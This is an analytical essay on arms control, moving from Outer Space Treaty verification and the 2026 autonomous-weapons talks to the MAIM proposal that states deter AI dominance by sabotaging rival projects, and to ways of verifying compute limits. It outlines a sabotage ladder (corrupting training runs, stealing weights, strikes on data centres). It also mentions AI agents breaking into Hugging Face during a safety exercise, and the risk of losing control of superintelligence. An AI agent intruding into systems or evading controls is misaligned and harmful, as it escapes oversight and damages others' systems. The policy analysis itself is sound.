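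When President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit in 1960, he insisted on verification through the United Nations. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified records to explain why his successor, John F. Kennedy, dropped this demand. Kennedy set up a secret committee of officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, the then-secret agency that ran the spy satellites. The committee unanimously advised him against any ban. Defense officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about the spy satellites. Inspectors might also miss a small warhead before launch, and the United States could not detect one already in orbit.

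Kennedy rejected this advice in July 1962. He questioned "whether our position on insistence on inspection must be maintained on all subjects" and asked what the United States could detect with its own equipment.

The Soviet Union had the same worry about inspectors. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, privately told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of what the Americans might demand. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on inspection, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban.

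The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 that October. It welcomed the two governments' stated intention to keep nuclear weapons out of space and called on all other states to do the same. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. Members may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, install them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The treaty lets members visit one another's bases on the Moon but doesn't provide for inspections in orbit, where a state is much more likely to put a bomb.

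Washington could accept such a weak arrangement because a small violation would have gained the Soviet Union very little. A bomb in low orbit passes near a given target only a few times a day, whereas a missile in a silo can reach it in about half an hour at any time. One of Kennedy's advisers said there would be reason to worry if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit, and the Soviet Union could not have hidden that many launches. For the single decision, suppose that q × C, the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss from it, is 20. If a secret bomb is worth 2 to its owner, the threat deters cheating as long as cheating raises a state's chance of being accused by more than 10 percentage points. If the bomb is worth 10, the increase has to exceed 50 points.

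The United States also had a weak fallback. According to Porteous, it developed two systems for shooting down satellites with nuclear-armed missiles. One could reach only satellites below about 370 kilometres and needed five hours to respond, and the other needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Using either would have risked damaging every country's satellites, as Starfish Prime had, though on a smaller scale. A third programme would have inspected satellites at close range, possibly with radiation detectors, but it lost its funding during the Vietnam War before its first test flight.

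No state is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the Outer Space Treaty may not be the reason. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, recounts that American plans for bomb-carrying satellites never got beyond the design stage, and that the Soviet Union scrapped its partial-orbit missile without having sent a warhead into orbit. Technical limits, tight budgets and public opinion had already stopped the Pentagon's more ambitious schemes for space in the 1950s. The Space Review's *Space and nuclear deterrence* gives other reasons for the superpowers' restraint towards each other's satellites. Each side expected an attack on satellites to look like the start of a nuclear war, and each had less need for dedicated anti-satellite weapons because it already had missiles that could hit satellites if necessary.

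Gilpatric called orbital bombs irrational before any rule banned them. Both governments therefore probably preferred mutual restraint even to being the only one to deploy. The ban helped by giving each more confidence in the other, since without it either might have built the weapon out of fear. The new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned of a "grim game" in which satellite bombers would lead to weapons to destroy them, then to countermeasures against those weapons. But the ban's success is weak evidence that a treaty can restrain a government that badly wants a weapon.

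Russia may now be such a government. The large satellite networks that make a nuclear explosion in space attractive did not exist when the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, so the temptation to break it is now much stronger. The treaty may still restrain Russia somewhat, if Kaushal is right that the political damage from a breach is Russia's main constraint.

Porteous argues that the technical obstacles to verification have disappeared, and proposes that states announce nuclear payloads in advance and agree on rules for inspecting one another's satellites in orbit. Satellites can now approach each other closely, but the claim that modern sensors can detect nuclear material from a significant distance is more doubtful. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector 100 metres away receives one ten-thousandth of what it would receive at one metre. A satellite that came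 much closer could look like an attacker. Inspecting the payload on the ground would be easier, but Russia would have to allow it.

### The veto of April 2024

The United States and Japan tried to reinforce the ban in the UN Security Council two months after the American warnings about a Russian weapon became public. Their draft resolution reaffirmed the duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit and called on states not to develop such weapons for that purpose. On 24 April 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Before that vote, Russia and China had proposed an amendment against all weapons in space, which failed because it got only seven of the nine votes it needed.

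Russia is still a party to the Outer Space Treaty despite the veto, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Conflict in Space Could Go Nuclear. It Doesn’t Have To* notes that a nuclear weapon in orbit would still be illegal. But the vote showed that the Security Council cannot punish a breach by one of its permanent members, so any penalty for launching Sputnik-S would have to come from governments acting outside the Council.

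Russia's veto is a reason to suspect somewhat more strongly that it plans to break the treaty, but it is not proof. A government with no such weapon could have voted yes with little to lose and embarrassed its accusers. However, Russia could also have had other reasons for the veto. The clause on development went further than the treaty does, and Russia had long wanted to cover conventional weapons as well.

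The vote also shows how a rule helps governments to condemn a rival together. Algeria, which buys most of its arms from Russia, voted for the American text, as did Mozambique and Sierra Leone. They might well have stayed out of a quarrel between the United States and Russia over a secret satellite, but they were willing to reaffirm a treaty. However, voting for the text required little of them, and China, whose trade matters most to Russia, still did not vote for it.

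### Tests of anti-satellite missiles

Governments have had more success with a narrower rule of conduct. On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile. The collision produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their capsules. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from Earth straight at their target. Unlike Andropov's 1983 moratorium, this commitment did not depend on other countries' restraint.

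Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same promise within months. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had done so, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution against such tests by 155 votes to 9, but few of those 155 countries could have destroyed a satellite. Of the four countries that had destroyed one, the United States voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

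The rule is unusually easy to verify. Any country with good radar can see the debris from a destroyed satellite, and early-warning satellites can see where the missile came from, so states that accept the rule don't have to reveal secrets to inspectors. The tradeoff is that the rule covers only one way of testing one kind of weapon. It affects deployment indirectly, because an air force will hesitate to rely on a missile that has never hit anything in space. This effect should be strongest in countries that have not yet run a test.

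No country destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after Harris's announcement. This is only weak evidence that the announcement restrained testing, because such tests were already rare. There were four between January 2007 and April 2022, or about one every four years. If that average rate had continued, the chance of seeing none in the next three years would have been 45%. It would take more than eleven years without a test for the chance to fall below 5%.

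Fear of debris might also have stopped the tests without any pledge. An American test in 1985 produced over 250 trackable pieces, one of which passed within a mile of the International Space Station fourteen years later, according to The Space Review. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000. That alarmed satellite operators so much that *Space and nuclear deterrence*, written well before the American pledge, suggested an international norm might take hold. The pledge may have strengthened a caution that was already growing, and it gives other governments a standard to cite against the next offender.

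Russia and China object that the pledge restricts tests but not weapons. A state that has made the pledge can still build and deploy anti-satellite missiles, and fire them in a war. The United States had already carried out its own tests, and it could use its missile defence interceptors against satellites, as it did in 2008. These points are true, but Russia and China had also carried out tests, so they would have given up no more than the United States did.

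Russia and China favor a treaty they first proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. It would forbid placing any weapon in space and threatening or using force against objects there. This would restrict deployment directly, and it would have outlawed the weapon the United States now admits to having in orbit. American officials have objected that the draft contains no means of verification and would let Russia and China keep their ground-based missiles. It would also be hard to decide whether repair satellites count as weapons.

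Each side has proposed to limit what it fears most from the other. The Russian and Chinese draft would keep American interceptors out of orbit, and the American pledge is aimed at the kind of missile test that Russia and China had carried out. Only the pledge has spread to other states. It required them to give up less than the draft would have, and compliance was by far easier to check.

### Voluntary rules for computer networks

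In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use computer networks. One is that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure through a cyber operation that violates its obligations under international law. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report by consensus that December. The same month, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

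No body investigates breaches of these norms, and each government decides whom to accuse. The norms have given governments a common text to cite in their accusations, but a state that denies responsibility can go on endorsing them while breaking them. The norms also do not clearly prohibit deployment. Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American utilities has not damaged anything yet, so China could argue that the access is consistent with the norm on infrastructure even if the United States proved who was behind it.

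### Autonomous weapons at the 2026 Geneva conference

Governments have not yet agreed on any rule for autonomous weapons. They have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 1995 members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them. Campaigners would like to repeat that success with autonomous weapons, but few generals had built their plans around blinding lasers, which probably made that ban easier to agree on.

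The GGE on LAWS, an expert group, has at least made progress on defining lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, as complaining that three years' work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

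Whether autonomous weapons are already in service depends on the definition. Activists say that armies have deployed drones able to strike on their own in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. Both may be right. Suppose an operator picks out a truck, the drone loses its radio link, and its software completes the attack. One lawyer could call that autonomous because no human controlled the final approach, while another could disagree because a human chose the target.

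The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding agreement and finish it within a year, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ* (2026). The conference's president suggested two years for a binding protocol, while the United States wanted five years for a non-binding document, according to Moise's *Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (2026), citing Reuters.

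Early on 21 November, the members agreed to two more years of UN talks on "killer robots" without deciding whether the resulting instrument would be legally binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the experts are to "develop" the instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts may recommend its legal status, including that of a binding protocol, the Turkish news site Anews reported, but any of the 128 members can still refuse.

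The American government holds that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. In a working paper of 4 November, summarized by Vesti.bg, it argued that states can adopt non-binding rules faster than a treaty and update them as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the states that ratified it and those that did not. It added that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise and so reduce the danger to civilians.

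The claim about speed is not very convincing, because the experts took three years to agree on a non-binding text. They disagreed about substance, and states that dislike a definition will resist it whether or not the document is binding. The claim about precision may be true of some weapons, but that is a reason to permit those weapons, which a treaty could still do, since its supporters also want to regulate some systems without banning them.

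Russia likewise maintains that existing law is sufficient, and its delegate, Konstantin Vorontsov, said it needs no modernization or adaptation. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Kommersant that Moscow also fears that rules written for "killer robots" would cover highly automated weapons already in service. This concern is reasonable, since for more than forty years some warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically. But Russia's conduct makes it harder to see this as its main motive. Rather than concentrate on the definition, it blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reported that diplomats told the Guardian Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans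 had looked for a compromise.

Israel also opposed the proposed treaty. According to Kozyulin, Israel holds that autonomy alone does not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because that depends on the conditions of combat and how people take part in its use.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that delay will make one harder to achieve. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its partners warned that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any law restricts them. This fits the history of other weapons, because armies accept a ban most easily before they depend on what it forbids. The armies that have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza may already be starting to depend on them.

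The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to adopt binding rules that ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly, and that restrict the development and use of all others. In August the ICRC called the experts' draft a strong enough basis for negotiations, and in November it regretted that the conference had not authorized negotiations immediately.

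The number of states that support a treaty depends on what they are asked to support. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that favour a legally binding one. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon. Reports also conflict over France and Germany. NPR lists them among the supporters of a timetable for binding rules, while the Guardian lists them among the opponents. Moise's account probably explains the discrepancy, since it describes both countries, along with Britain, as supporting negotiations but undecided on whether the result should be binding.

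Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could leave the consensus forum and write their own, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred countries joined that ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, some of them supplied by the United States. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shame some buyers and discourage some manufacturers, but it would not bind the armies whose weapons prompted it.

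A treaty that required human control over each attack would be hard to enforce, even if every major power joined. A foreign observer who watches a drone hit a truck cannot tell whether an operator approved the strike. A ban on a whole class of weapons, such as small drones that hunt people without a radio link, would be easier to check, because investigators could examine wreckage for a receiver. But armies would be less likely to accept such a ban, because it would restrict them more.

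### Whether treaties can do what threats cannot

In *Deterrence as the MacGuffin*, David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that governments have neglected treaties on space because they are preoccupied with deterrence. A MacGuffin is an object that everybody in a film chases without asking much about it. Koplow argues that a deterrent threat only tries to persuade a rival not to attack, whereas an arms control treaty can reduce the weapons themselves. The United States has combined deterrence and arms control for nuclear weapons since the Cold War, but in space it has relied on deterrence alone.

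Koplow thinks deterrence works less well in space than with nuclear weapons and arms control could work better. The United States depends on satellites more than its rivals do, so its threat to shoot down their satellites if they shoot down its own is a weaker deterrent. A mutual ban is attractive to the United States because it has more to lose from a war in orbit. Russia and China might find a ban less attractive for the same reason, although China's growing reliance on satellites should weaken this objection over time.

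Koplow's main argument fits some treaties much better than others. The INF Treaty removed missiles on both sides, which no threat had achieved. The Outer Space Treaty is a promise not to deploy certain weapons, so it removed none, and a state can break it as soon as it has a satellite ready. Its rivals then have to decide whether to punish it, the same decision they would face if they had threatened to retaliate. Koplow concedes that arms control brings persistent disputes over verification, compliance and enforcement, and he wants it to supplement deterrence, not replace it.

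Sceptics concentrate on those disputes. Ford wrote *Arms Control in Outer Space* (2020) while he was an American assistant secretary of state. He examined why modern attempts at arms control in space had failed, but also looked for ways international efforts might still reduce risks and increase transparency. The American pledge on missile tests two years later was a modest step of that sort.

A paper published by the Secure World Foundation, an American organization that studies space policy, warns that vaguely worded norms may make space less stable. Negotiators often reach consensus by leaving out detail, and states may then believe that a rule protects them when it does not. The paper also argues that verification becomes mere monitoring if nobody accuses the violator after detecting a breach. Even after the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the INF Treaty, Russia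 went on to deploy the 9M729 missile.

A rule that binds both sides can sometimes reassure governments that want a weapon only because they fear a rival will get it first. Many governments are in this position, and a threat cannot reassure them. The sceptics are right, though, that a rule without a penalty will not hold back a government that badly wants a weapon. A rule can also clarify what would trigger retaliation, which threats often leave unclear. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, suggested at a Nuclear Threat Initiative discussion in November 2026 that governments agree to leave alone certain satellites that support their nuclear forces. An agreed list of these satellites would need no inspectors, and each government could still decide for itself how to respond to an attack on one of them. No such list exists, partly because each government would have to reveal which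 of its satellites mattered most.

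## States threatening to disable each other's AI projects

The United States and China have no agreement on how powerful an AI system either may build. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rival states restrain each other with threats instead. They argue that if one state came close to gaining overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that a state that foresaw this would not seek such power. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

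### The threat and the ladder of responses

The threats are meant to deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. The clearest example of such an attempt is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. The superintelligence's owner might then be able to locate a rival's nuclear submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. If the owner lost control of the AI, the rival would also be in danger. Both possibilities give the rival a reason to act before the project is finished.

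Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses:

1. Spying on developers' messages, phones and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training runs, making chips fail more often or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, for example with missiles.
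5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury a data centre to protect it, but they estimate this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction.

Several measures are meant to keep these threats from starting a war. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, and would build large data centres far from cities. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and pariah states, and accept inspections so that rivals could tell a project that uses AI to build better AI from a data centre that runs chatbots. They would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited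 missile defences in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

MAIM has all four parts of a retaliation commitment. The trigger is an intelligence recursion, detection relies on spies and later on inspectors, and the response is sabotage. The assurance is that a state running ordinary AI services will be left alone.

In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM it prevents a rival from acquiring a capability. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Most steps on the ladder are therefore deterrence by denial, and only the last clearly adds a punishment.

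Sabotage may leave a state hardly worse off than if it had held back. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a state that halts its AI programme loses it just as surely as one whose programme is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state, and trying to build it costs 10. If rivals have a chance s of stopping the project, trying is worth (1 − s) × 100 − 10 on average, so the state will try unless s is above 90%. If superintelligence were worth only 20, a chance above 50% would deter the state. The more a state values superintelligence, the more reliable sabotage has to be to deter it.

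If a failed attempt also brought a penalty of 50, the required chance would fall from 90% to 60%. But a penalty that large would probably have to come from the top of the ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair argument for making the threats, but against such a state they would delay superintelligence without deterring the state from pursuing it.

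Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. That is true of denial, but a rival that mistakes sabotage for an accident, as happened with Stuxnet, can't learn from it what to stop doing.

Secret sabotage also weakens the assurance, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no reason to hold back. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI, tested MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret while continuing their own. Each government would be tempted to keep sabotaging, because it benefits from slowing even a competitor that stays within the limits.

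### Whether a rival could see the trigger

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are easiest to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too fast for intelligence agencies to react. The agencies would have to watch at least a dozen American developers and others in China and Europe. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

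Misjudging a rival's progress could be disastrous whether it leads a state to attack or to wait. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. If the United States attacked, it would be punishing a state that had not crossed the line. But if it waited and China really was racing ahead, it might face a rival with superintelligence.

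Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would have these fears in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives them reasons to accept inspections. They are right that the fears do not depend on MAIM, but a government that has prepared attacks and announced what would trigger them is probably more likely to act on a false alarm. Inspections would reduce that danger only once they were in place.

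Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis argues that a state can only threaten to respond to something it can see, and without inspections it may not be able to see a recursion. To get inspections in the first place, it might have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which would be harder to justify.

The trigger is also unclear. Developers hand their research to AI gradually, so a rival may never find a moment that justifies an attack. Political scientists call this salami slicing. Abecassis adds that a model's abilities are hard to predict, even for its developers, and can improve after training ends. A recursion is also about the last point where a rival could intervene, and if it took only weeks, the rival might not have time to respond.

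Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years, that governments can clarify the trigger through talks, and that early, mild sabotage can signal that a state has gone too far. They also argue that vague triggers can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was destructive enough, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

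That last example supports the case for MAIM less than it seems to, because it concerns the use of a weapon, whereas MAIM has to stop a rival from building one. The vague American threat did not prevent China from placing code in American utilities, and placing the code is much closer to what MAIM would have to deter.

Abecassis would move the trigger to an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could see this activity more easily and would have more time to respond. But the trigger would then cover much ordinary business, so fewer governments would accept it, and a threat to bomb a chip factory that had harmed nobody would be hard to believe.

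### Whether sabotage would work

Even if a state detected the trigger, it might not be able to stop the project. Developers monitor training runs closely and save copies as they go, so they can usually restart from a copy made before an attack. Abecassis estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, and says that neither cyberattacks nor even missile strikes halted AI development in any of the exercises.

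Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, a visible attack by a known attacker, and a counterattack that was almost certain to succeed. They argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has none of these features to the same degree. A state that loses a data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere.

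They also point out that a state can deter sabotage of its own AI projects. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering an attack on American data centres would have to weigh that threat, and might prefer the risk of American dominance. The United States could strengthen this deterrent by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI projects. Commitments to retaliate could therefore protect a bid for dominance as well as prevent one.

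Hendrycks and Khoja object that Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation, when it only needs to disrupt a project in time. They note that the most advanced AI requires enormous data centres and fragile supply chains, and that its developers have lax security. A reply below Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a model's weights can also stop a bid for dominance, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

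These replies make a stronger case that threats can delay AI projects than that they can prevent them, and they depend on the projects staying vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence better than a race because it slows both sides down. But it warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would discourage states from fortifying data centres, but they also want developers to protect model weights from criminals and terrorists. Developers would then need security that stops these groups but not foreign intelligence services, and they might not be able to calibrate it that precisely.

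Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later put rough numbers on the argument. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes in them matter. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

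### Whether the threats would prevent a war or start one

Rehman and his RAND colleagues worried most about stability. Mazarr recounts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that they predicted each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because neither could tell when the moment of danger had come. They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

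The number of targets depends on the aim. Destroying a country's whole AI industry might require hundreds of strikes, but interrupting one enormous training run might require only a few. The worry about paranoia is harder to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja say that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce paranoia, and that the state trying to dominate others would be the aggressor. But a government under attack is unlikely to see itself as the aggressor, especially if it thought it was improving a commercial product.

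A formal model helps to explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide here. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a state considers a nuclear first strike that would cost I and has a chance π of disarming the enemy. If the strike fails, the enemy's retaliation costs D. The state attacks only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π) × D] / π.

With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 10%, victory would have to be worth more than 9,100 for an attack to be worthwhile. Doubling D raises this to 18,100. More destructive retaliation makes an attack less attractive because the state can avoid the damage by not attacking.

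In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people, holding back offers no such safety. If a rival builds the AI and controls it, the state that held back is, by assumption in the model, dominated. If the rival loses control, both suffer the catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe whoever builds the AI. A state that expects its rival to go ahead faces this danger anyway, so the danger gives it no reason to stop. It would have a reason if its stopping also made the rival stop, as might happen under an enforced agreement. Sabotage would have to succeed before the race is won, because no response is possible afterward.

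Other assumptions give a less gloomy result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The loser may still share some of the benefits. A state that is ahead may be able to pause from a position of strength, while one that is behind is tempted to cut corners. The model shows how much harm a state must expect from racing before pausing serves its own interest. Credible threats of sabotage would increase the expected harm. So would a greater fear of losing control of AI, without the same risk of war.

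Governments may also do nothing about a rival's AI project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a preventive war. But they might still risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, particularly if they could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. Better monitoring might therefore make an attack more likely during a real intelligence explosion, even if it prevented attacks based on false alarms.

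Mazarr doubts that any single advance will let a state disarm its rivals because, in this view, superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and affect some fields years before others. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its AI industry and society harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, and recommends developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces.

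If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, these proposals are much safer than MAIM. If it is sudden, a promise not to attack will be hard to keep. Hiding, dispersing and fortifying data centres would also make them more resilient to attack but much harder for anyone to inspect, a drawback that Mazarr does not discuss.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. They also plan a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. A government hit by runaway agents could mistake the accident for sabotage, so such a channel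 would be useful whether or not states adopted MAIM.

### What states could check

Both MAIM and any treaty that might replace it depend on what rivals can learn about each other's AI.

| What a state could check | What it shows | What it misses | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Where most computing power is | Smuggled chips, secret sites, small clusters, better algorithms | Inspectors could start now; reliable tracking of every chip is further off |
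| Power use and satellite images | That a large site exists and is running | What it is computing; small sites | Usable now |
| Records of training runs | What a declared cluster was used for | Undeclared clusters; what the finished model will do | Early research |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Whether work stays within agreed limits | Older chips, altered chips, better algorithms | Perhaps several years away |

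Counting chips is the most practical starting point. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a few factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. An agreement could set a threshold of computing power and require states to account for everything above it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) analyses how to enforce such a rule for specialized AI chips, but leaves open whether a state could break an agreement using ordinary consumer chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible now, although it takes many inspectors and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

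Power use can help reveal data centres that a state has not declared. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but a cluster of 100 needs only 140 kilowatts, as much as many ordinary buildings use. Power use also doesn't reveal whether a large site is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's computers and the outside world to produce evidence of how the computers were used, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. Inspectors would still need other methods to check that the developer's account was true and that the work was allowed, and the monitoring would not reveal clusters they did not know existed.

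Chips could also do some of the checking themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor attached to each AI chip that could confirm the chip had kept to agreed rules, or prevent it from breaking them, without revealing the rest of the chip's work. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security that makes states refuse inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest easing it another way, by having an AI system examine a site and report only whether it complied.

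Rivals would have to trust the extra processor. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency once deliberately weakened American encryption standards, and China might suspect that an American chip had been weakened too. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the processor together, or that each bloc supply its own, with the chip shutting down if the two processors disagree.

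Inspectors would also have to check that factories had built the chips as designed. Aarne and Petrie propose that they examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. The inspectors would have a 10% chance of examining at least one altered device if a state had altered 100, a 63% chance if it had altered 1,000, and a 99% chance if it had altered 5,000. This testing would help against a secret training run large enough to need many chips. It would be almost useless against a state that wanted to smuggle out a finished model, because that might take only one altered device.

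None of these methods deals well with algorithmic progress. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. States would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict the research that produces these improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might check such restrictions, but warns that the same work could guide anyone trying to evade them. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, which would no longer be enough once AI could do the research itself.

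Developers might also spread one training run across many small clusters, each below the threshold. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting data traffic, but a competent state might disguise it.

A finished model is even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Inspectors could watch the destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty, but no state can yet prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors also can't determine everything a model will be able to do from records of its training, because developers can improve it afterwards.

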